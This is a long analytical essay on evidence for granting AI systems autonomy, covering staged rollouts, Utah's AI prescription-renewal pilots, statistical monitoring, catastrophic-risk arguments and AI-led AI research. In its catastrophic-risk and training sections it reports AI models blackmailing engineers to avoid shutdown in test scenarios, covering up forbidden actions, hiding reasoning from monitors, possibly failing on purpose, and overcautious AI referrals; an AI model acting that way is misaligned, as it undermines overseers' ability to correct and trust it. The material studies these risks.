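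The same bias affects informal decisions, and a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge, but that helps only if somebody challenges it. The owner can ask a person who gains nothing from the release to argue that the system is unsafe, and require the author to answer in the document. The owner can also plant a flaw in a draft, such as results from an older version of the agent, to test whether the critic finds it. None of this will reveal a doubt that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to start with limited autonomy.

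### Stages, and conditions for moving between them

An owner can begin with a few users or tasks and have people approve every output. If the results are good enough, the owner can let outputs take effect immediately and have people check all of them afterward, then only a random sample, and eventually perhaps none. Approval prevents harm, whereas a check the next day can only limit it, for instance by reaching a patient before she takes the wrong pill. Checking a 5% sample prevents very little harm, but the owner can still use it to measure the failure rate.

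The owner should write down the conditions for moving between stages before the first stage begins. By the time results arrive, customers are waiting and the budget has been set for fewer reviewers, so the owner can be tempted to accept 96% agreement instead of 98%. The conditions for moving back matter even more, because they have to work quickly and against the owner's interest. A good one is triggered by an event that anyone can recognize, such as one serious injury, and restores full review before anyone has found the cause. The owner also has to keep enough reviewers available, because without them the only option is to shut the system down.

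Developers who release a system in stages accept some failures in order to learn. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is reasonable for new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but not when a failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society.

### Using each period to justify the next

An owner only has to show that a system will probably get through the next period of operation without a mishap, not that it will be safe for its whole life. If it does, the longer record can support a longer period. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how long each period can be.

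The assessor starts with some confidence that the design is perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it assumes the least favorable failure rate if the design is imperfect.

Suppose the assessor is 82% confident that a design is perfect, and imagine 1,000 such designs, of which 820 are perfect. If the other 180 failed very often, nearly all would fail in the first period, and if they failed very rarely, they would probably survive the next period too. The worst case is in between, where each has about a 48% chance of surviving a period. About 86 of them would survive the first period, and 41 would also survive a second of the same length. So 906 designs would have a clean record after one period, and 861 of those (95%) would survive the next.

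The initial confidence the assessor needs depends on the length of the next period:

| Next period, compared with the record so far | To be 90% confident of no mishap | To be 95% confident | To be 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

By comparison, Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who started with no knowledge, could be 95% confident only about a period one-nineteenth as long as the record. The method therefore gains a lot from the initial belief, but for very long periods it adds almost nothing to that belief, as the last row shows.

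These periods are measured by amount of use, which accumulates faster as a fleet grows. If a manufacturer adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time. Confidence that covers a further five times the past driving then lasts only about 1.45 (√6 − 1) times as long as the fleet has been running, instead of five times as long.

Suppose the company with 100,000 agents starts with ten and changes the number once a month, always requiring 95% confidence that the month will pass without serious harm. With 92% initial confidence, it could run 50 agents in the second month, 300 in the third, 1,800 in the fourth, and all 100,000 in the seventh. With 82% initial confidence, it couldn't run all 100,000 until the sixteenth month.

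That is very fast, and it depends on the company being nearly certain from the start that its agents will never do serious harm. The company would have to get that confidence from a simple safeguard that prevents every serious harm, rather than from the model.

For a short trial of a driverless car on public roads, Bishop and colleagues let the assessor substitute a very low accident rate for perfection, which they don't expect anyone to believe in. An assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence that each period will be accident-free, can allow three times the past driving in the next period. One car could drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. The approximation is good for about 100 car-months, because even at that accident rate, the chance of an accident over that much driving would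 be 1%.

The argument also requires each period to resemble the last, so it can justify more of the same work but not a new type of work. A single mishap caused by the design proves the design was not perfect, so the owner needs a different argument from then on.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to process prescription renewals in Utah, under an agreement that temporarily relaxed state rules. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

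The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would require physicians to review every decision the AI made for the first 250 patients before anything went to the pharmacy. Physicians would review the AI's decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, then 5–10% of prescription renewals each month. The agreement names benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numbers for them.

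Fortune (2026) reported in January that the figure was 250 renewals for each group of medicines. This was not in the original agreement, but it is close to the current rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group can leave the first stage once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in it, if the office approves. The change matters because the original list had nearly 200 medicines, so 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per medicine on average. Even now, a medicine that accounts for 2% of its group would have only about five reviewed renewals when the group left the first stage.

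Utah set numerical thresholds for later pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. In pilots where AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment, such as one for mild acne, two physicians must approve each prescription at first. To move past this stage, the AI needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any case that its rules required it to hand over. A severe adverse event sends the pilot back to full review.

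### What the results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the other 9%, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the 9%, the first physician had wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it handed over.

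Nobody has a record of 250 renewals without a disagreement. Legion's standard would allow four disagreements in 250, and Doctronic's rate would produce more than 20. Even the 97% would fall short, and that figure is generous. The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

But disagreement is a poor measure of failure here. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to its medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If that is right, even a careful physician might fail Legion's test, and the easiest way to pass would be to use reviewers who rarely object. A better test would count renewals that could have caused serious harm. Doctronic has rated its disagreements on a published risk scale, and about three months into the pilot, none was rated worse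 than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Those were the company's own ratings, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Suppose physicians found no serious errors in 250 independent renewals. The 95% upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 1.2%, or 240 errors in 20,000 renewals. (Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year.) Another 1,000 renewals without a serious error in the second stage would lower the bound to 0.24%, or 48 in 20,000. The second stage therefore provides most of the evidence, but physicians find mistakes in that stage only after patients have the medicine. The first 250 renewals may also not be independent, since many patients return to renew a second or third medicine.

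In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about current patients, but not about what happens when review stops. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the partnership began. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review.

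Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because many of its referrals were overly cautious. The extra approvals would come from cases that the AI now refers, so the record of approved renewals provides no evidence about them. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of this sort of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's office said it was not rushing to make the system less cautious.

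### How users widen autonomy in practice

Users of coding agents seldom follow a plan like Utah's. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Experience can be good evidence if the user has checked enough similar sessions. Finding no serious failures in 750 sessions puts an upper bound of about 0.4% per session on the rate of serious failures, compared with 14% after only 20 sessions.

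But users don't have to check changes or count failures, and a user who pays less attention over time will notice fewer failures even if just as many occur. Users also don't have to decide in advance what would justify going back to manual approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy wants pilots to leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and granting autonomy based on experience without counting failures is closer to following a schedule. A user could get much of the benefit of a staged plan by reading every change in one session out of ten and returning to manual approval after the first serious mistake.

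### Repeated checks after release

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data, but an owner who monitors a system looks repeatedly. If each month's data get a separate test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Checking after every case and widening autonomy the first time the numbers look good is more dangerous, because a bad system will sometimes have a lucky run.

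Sequential tests solve this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s. Suppose one serious error in 1,000 renewals is acceptable and one in 200 is not. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. A serious error is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. Each correct renewal multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. If the score reaches 20, full review resumes. Two errors in the first 57 renewals would trigger this, as would three in the first 459. At the acceptable rate, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

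The same score can justify moving up when it falls to 1/20. That takes 747 renewals without a serious error, compared with 598 for a test that checks the results only once, so being able to check at any time requires about 25% more cases. Each error adds about 400 cases to the total.

A long good record can delay the alarm. After 3,000 correct renewals, it would take ten errors in quick succession to bring the score up to 20. An owner worried about deterioration should keep a separate alarm score that never falls below 1, and accept an occasional false alarm.

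The score includes only reviewed cases. If the AI processed 2,000 renewals a month and one in 200 contained a serious error, about ten errors a month would reach patients. A 5% sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

### Failures that nobody was looking for

Reviewers find only the problems they look for. In Utah they check whether each prescription renewal was appropriate, whether the medical history was accurate, and whether the AI noticed symptoms and drug interactions. But if easy renewals led patients to see their doctors less often, some would learn of a serious illness too late, even if every renewal was correct. The agreement limits this risk by allowing only a certain number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician.

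Reports from outside can reveal such failures. Pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a physician, and patients can complain directly to the state. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic must report every complaint it receives and every adverse outcome of a renewal that it learns about. The office says pilots that start new treatment must report severe events within 24 hours.

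A lack of reports is much weaker evidence than a lack of errors in reviewed cases, because a patient may not connect an illness with a prescription renewal two months earlier. If only one harmed patient in ten reported it, 1,000 unreviewed renewals without a report would be compatible with harm in up to 3% of them, compared with 0.3% if every harmed patient reported it. Reporting forms need room for problems that don't fit a category. Someone also has to compare reports from different patients, because five people with five doctors might each report dizziness after a renewal, and none of the doctors would have reason to suspect the AI.

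## When a single failure could be catastrophic

Utah can return a prescription pilot to full review after one serious injury, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways before their mistakes in construction zones had hurt anyone. Learning from early failures doesn't help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, meaning harm too great to repair or make up for later. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), give cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as examples of what advanced AI might lead to. They think much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions by AI companies.

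The argument that the usual methods fall short for such systems has three premises:

1. Testers cannot let the failure happen even once, so they have no failures from which to estimate a rate.
2. Nobody knows the most harm the system could do, so a few very rare events may account for most of the expected harm.
3. A capable system may fail by choice, at the moment when failure matters most, so its behavior on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to its behavior on critical ones.

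If all three are true, no record of good behavior that a company could realistically collect would justify letting the system act alone. But there is a serious objection to each.

### A failure that cannot happen even once

Suppose a company wants to show that each copy of a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it needs three million copy-years without a catastrophe. It could run three million copies for a year, but if the true chance were one in 1,000, the test would cause about 3,000 catastrophes, the first within about three hours.

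The best objection is that testers can separate a system's decision from its consequences. They can connect a model to a simulated power grid and count every attempt to shut it down as a failure, without anyone losing power. In principle, they could observe thousands of failures this way. This works if the model acts the same way in the simulation as it would on a real grid, which is doubtful for models that often recognize tests.

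People have also ruled out catastrophes by calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. No small trial could settle the question, so they calculated how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, and concluded that the reaction would die out. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. The physicists could trust a calculation because they understood the reaction far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

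### Harm with no known ceiling

Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose an agent causes 20 incidents a year. Most cost $1,000, and each tenfold larger loss is roughly a fifth as likely, up to a ceiling of $1 billion:

| Loss | Chance per incident | Expected number in 100 incidents | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | 80 | $800 |
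| $10,000 | 16% | 16 | $1,600 |
| $100,000 | 3.2% | 3.2 | $3,200 |
| $1 million | 0.64% | 0.64 | $6,400 |
| $10 million | 0.128% | 0.13 | $12,800 |
| $100 million | 0.0256% | 0.026 | $25,600 |
| $1 billion | 0.0064% | 0.0064 | $64,000 |

The true average loss is $114,400 per incident. But after five years and 100 incidents, the owner has an 85% chance of having seen no loss above $1 million. Records without such a loss average about $12,000 per incident, roughly a tenth of the true figure. More than half of the true average comes from billion-dollar losses, which the owner would see about once every 780 years on average.

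The largest possible loss matters just as much, and the record provides almost no evidence about it. If the same pattern continued up to $1 trillion, the average loss would be about $920,000 per incident, eight times as high, but the first 100 incidents would look almost the same.

Engineers can build ceilings on losses into real systems. If a payment limit stopped every loss in this example at $1 million, the average would fall to $13,600, and five years of incidents would usually give an estimate within a factor of three of that. This solves the problem for an agent that can only spend money, provided the limit works. (Knight Capital had a $2 million position limit that was not enforced.) The approach helps much less with a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the only sure ceiling on deaths is the number of people alive.

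### Failure at the worst moment

A worn relay is as likely to fail on a quiet day as in an emergency, but a system that pursues goals might be more likely to fail in the emergency. If it had a goal that its owner would forbid, its best strategy would be to build a clean record by doing ten thousand small tasks well, and to act on the goal only when the owner could no longer stop it.

Today's models don't seem to work like that. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes serious misbehavior but attributes it to bad habits learned when developers reward models for hard-to-check work, rather than to intentional sabotage. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Both pieces nonetheless express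 serious worry about future models. Some recent behavior is also less innocent than a bad habit. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

The argument holds equally well if failures are more common when the stakes are high for some reason other than deliberate sabotage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the training that taught those models to behave well used ordinary chats without tools. When a model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it apparently treated the situation as the opening of a story and acted as an AI would in such a story, based on the text it had learned from. Misbehavior was more common when the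 scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

A model that fails when its situation resembles the plot of a thriller could process invoices for years without trouble and then fail in its first real emergency.

### Counting near misses

Nuclear regulators can't measure how often meltdowns happen by waiting for them, so they study precursors, which are events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979. For each event, its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

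Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have ten precursor events, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage. Adding the chances and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimate of one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. Showing a rate that low from an accident-free record would take three million reactor-years.

A precursor helps only if somebody acts on it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the problem in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979. That month the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake,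 and part of the core melted.

AI companies have begun to look for near misses too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four incidents. Staff later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

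That is reassuring about break-ins of this kind. But the initial scan looked for signs of internet access, so the search would not have found near misses that left no such signs. The rate also depends heavily on what is counted. There were about two break-ins per 100,000 runs in the first search, where the models might have had internet access, and fewer than one per 100 million transcripts in the last.

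AI companies lack the other half of the nuclear method. A nuclear engineer can list the valves and pumps that stand between a stuck valve and a meltdown, and knows roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has such a list for the steps between a model breaking into one company and a catastrophe, so nobody can say whether four break-ins imply a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. A system that failed deliberately would also avoid near misses or conceal them. Near misses are therefore more useful as a warning than as a measure of risk. An increase means something is wrong, but a system can still be unsafe if they stop.

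### Showing that a system cannot cause the harm

If a system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, its motives and failure rate don't matter. Assessors can identify the steps a catastrophe would require, pick a difficult one that the system could not avoid, and test whether the system can do it under favorable conditions, with good tools, expert prompting and extra training. If the system fails by a wide margin, it cannot complete the sequence. This is strong evidence because it requires neither a catastrophe nor a long record of use. Kutasov and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that models in May 2026 were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks.

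Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve, though, and this can happen quickly. A year or two ago, a company might have argued that its models couldn't break into a well-run organization without expert help. The cybersecurity incidents make that hard to argue now. A test could also understate a model's ability, either because the model did badly on purpose or because the testers didn't know how to get its best work out of it.

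Another limitation that has protected people is weakening. Models used to have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read what they were planning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

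Inability also conflicts with usefulness. A company wants an agent that can find security holes in its software, but such an agent can also find them in other people's.

### How far alignment training carries over

If a system could cause a catastrophe, its owner needs reason to think that it won't. Its training is one source of evidence. Developers can't train a system on every dangerous situation, so the strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether good behavior learned in some situations carries over to very different ones.

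Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They gave copies of the model different extra training and measured how often each one misbehaved:

| Extra training | Share of dilemmas in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in near copies of the test | 15% |
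| Near copies again, with answers that reasoned about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% or less |

The last result is the most encouraging because the model only gave advice in a chat during that training, but in the test it had to act, using tools, when its own goals were at stake. The training also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near copies. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

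Training on the near copies produced a good score but did not reduce misbehavior on a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar material, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than later models that were trained in other ways. An assessor who sees a score near zero should therefore ask what the developer trained on, because training on the test can hide a problem without fixing it.

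In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical training in good behavior could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had learned from beforehand. So an assessor can't predict how a model will behave from the last stage of its training alone.

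By December, Anthropic's own view was less optimistic than these experiments might suggest. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods carry over from advice to blackmail scenarios, mostly in older and smaller models, whereas Lindsey was describing what usually happens. But to rely on training to prevent a catastrophe, one needs it to carry over every time, including to situations nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

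### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. If they could read a model's goals directly, they could answer the third premise, since a model that was waiting for a chance to act would have to represent its plan somewhere in those calculations.

Interpretability researchers are not close to fully understanding how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward solving specific problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly to understand models fully, and now gives more attention to safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

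Researchers can test a monitor of a model's internal activity by training models to have hidden goals and checking whether the monitor detects them. If it detects 95 of 100 such goals, then detecting none in a new model is some evidence that the model has no hidden goals. That evidence is weaker if the hidden goals that arise in ordinary training differ from the ones researchers plant.

### How small a risk would be small enough

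Even perfect evidence would need a limit to compare it with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that in 2024 companies used capability thresholds, which define what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, and did not seem to use risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to apply them directly. They recommend setting a risk threshold first, deriving capability thresholds from it, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

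Britain's existing limit for major industrial sites is one accident with 50 deaths in 5,000 years, which averages one death per century. At the same average, a disaster that killed five million people could be allowed only once in 500 million years, and no test could distinguish that rate from once in 500,000 years.

A threshold also needs to specify whether it applies to each model or to all models together, because a risk that may sound tolerable for one model adds up across many. If five companies each released four models a year for ten years, and each model had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18%.

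Developers mostly describe the risk in words. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change in its own rating from "very low" to "low", but readers can't tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 100,000, and they can't add up the ratings of several companies. A rough numerical range, with the reasons for it, would be more useful, even if the top of the range were 100 times the bottom.

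### Fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was demanding that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of US citizens and the other on fully autonomous weapons, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026). The department held that it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

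Anthropic refused. In its statement, the company defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no person involved. It accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

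Officials threatened to compel Anthropic under a law from the 1950s and to label it a supply-chain risk, a label that Notebookcheck says is normally reserved for companies with possible links to hostile states. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Anthropic planned to go to court after the government penalized it, according to TechCentral.ie.

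American policy does not ban such weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt, but sets no maximum failure rate. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though there is an exception for supervised systems that defend a ship or base against fast attacks.

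"Reliable enough" has no agreed meaning for autonomous weapons, and it would differ between uses. A gun that shoots down missiles over open water has a narrow operating domain and few innocent targets. A drone that looks for enemy soldiers in a city has neither advantage, so the same model might be acceptable in the gun but not in the drone. There is a real case for autonomy where a person would be too slow, because a crew may be killed while waiting for approval.

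The three premises apply only partly. A single drone can kill a limited number of people, and testers can use dummy targets. But if thousands of drones run the same model, one mistake can repeat across all of them, as Patriot's misclassifications could have across its batteries, and an attack on the wrong country's forces could start a war. An enemy will also look for inputs that cause such mistakes. The evidence about attacks on game-playing programs and shared errors between models justifies Anthropic's caution about weapons that choose human targets over a wide area. The case for caution is weaker for narrow defensive systems, which militaries have decades of experience with.

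### AI that leads AI research

AI companies face a less visible version of the same decision internally. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research but did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Anthropic screens every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion actions.

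The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its risk assessors. Those evaluators could check the estimate.

AI research can lead to catastrophe in a way that most office work can't, because a flaw can pass from one model to the next. If an AI system made a subtle mistake in training its successor, or introduced a flaw on purpose, the successor might be more capable, harder to check and in charge of training the next model.

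AI does this work well when the results are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a separate test, in audits and on larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because solutions can be scored on a benchmark instead of by a person's judgment. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may overlook errors. The warning applies to preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, because that work is also hard to supervise.

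In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considers when people could hand safety research over to AI entirely. Clymer argues that researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents that can be trusted to continue the work, rather than try to make a vastly superhuman system safe themselves. The agents must be at least as good a choice as the humans they replace, who might not solve the problem either, but they don't have to be provably safe.

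The evidence would come partly from long tasks. If agents did six months of research well, developers could consider giving them more. But an agent might do those six months well and then betray its developers when they ask it to build its successor. Clymer thinks developers might be able to detect such a plan. Clymer considers this problem more tractable than a massive change in conditions, in which agents that were honest during the tests gradually go wrong in work unlike anything they have done before. One suggestion is to use a varied group of agents that notice and repair each other's faults.

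That could help if the agents really differ, but language models make many of the same errors, so a group of agents could all drift in the same direction and agree that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's current arrangement, where AI leads a quarter of the work and people can still intervene, is much easier to defend than the one Clymer describes. But if AI's share of the work keeps growing, the company could end up with the arrangement Clymer describes without ever deciding to.

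### The case for going ahead anyway

People cause catastrophes too. Operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems to finish a test, and governments have come close to nuclear war through misunderstanding. Forethought, a research organization, argues that on many plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by how good the decisions are, so handing them to AI may be desirable if AI would decide better. This is hard to dismiss in principle, but applying it requires evidence that AI decides better in rare and critical situations, which is very hard to get.

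Society allowed aircraft, vaccines and reactors on incomplete evidence, without proof that they could not cause a disaster, and improved them after accidents. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to follow a similar course, and points out that it spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. Regulators insist on this in hospitals and aviation, but AI is spreading quickly inside AI companies, where the share of research led by Claude grew from 1% to 26% in five months. Learning from accidents also works only if people are still able to learn after them.

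Delaying advanced AI also has drawbacks. Suppose that advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through medical research. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction. But a delay would reduce the risk very little if nobody used the time to improve the tests or the safeguards.
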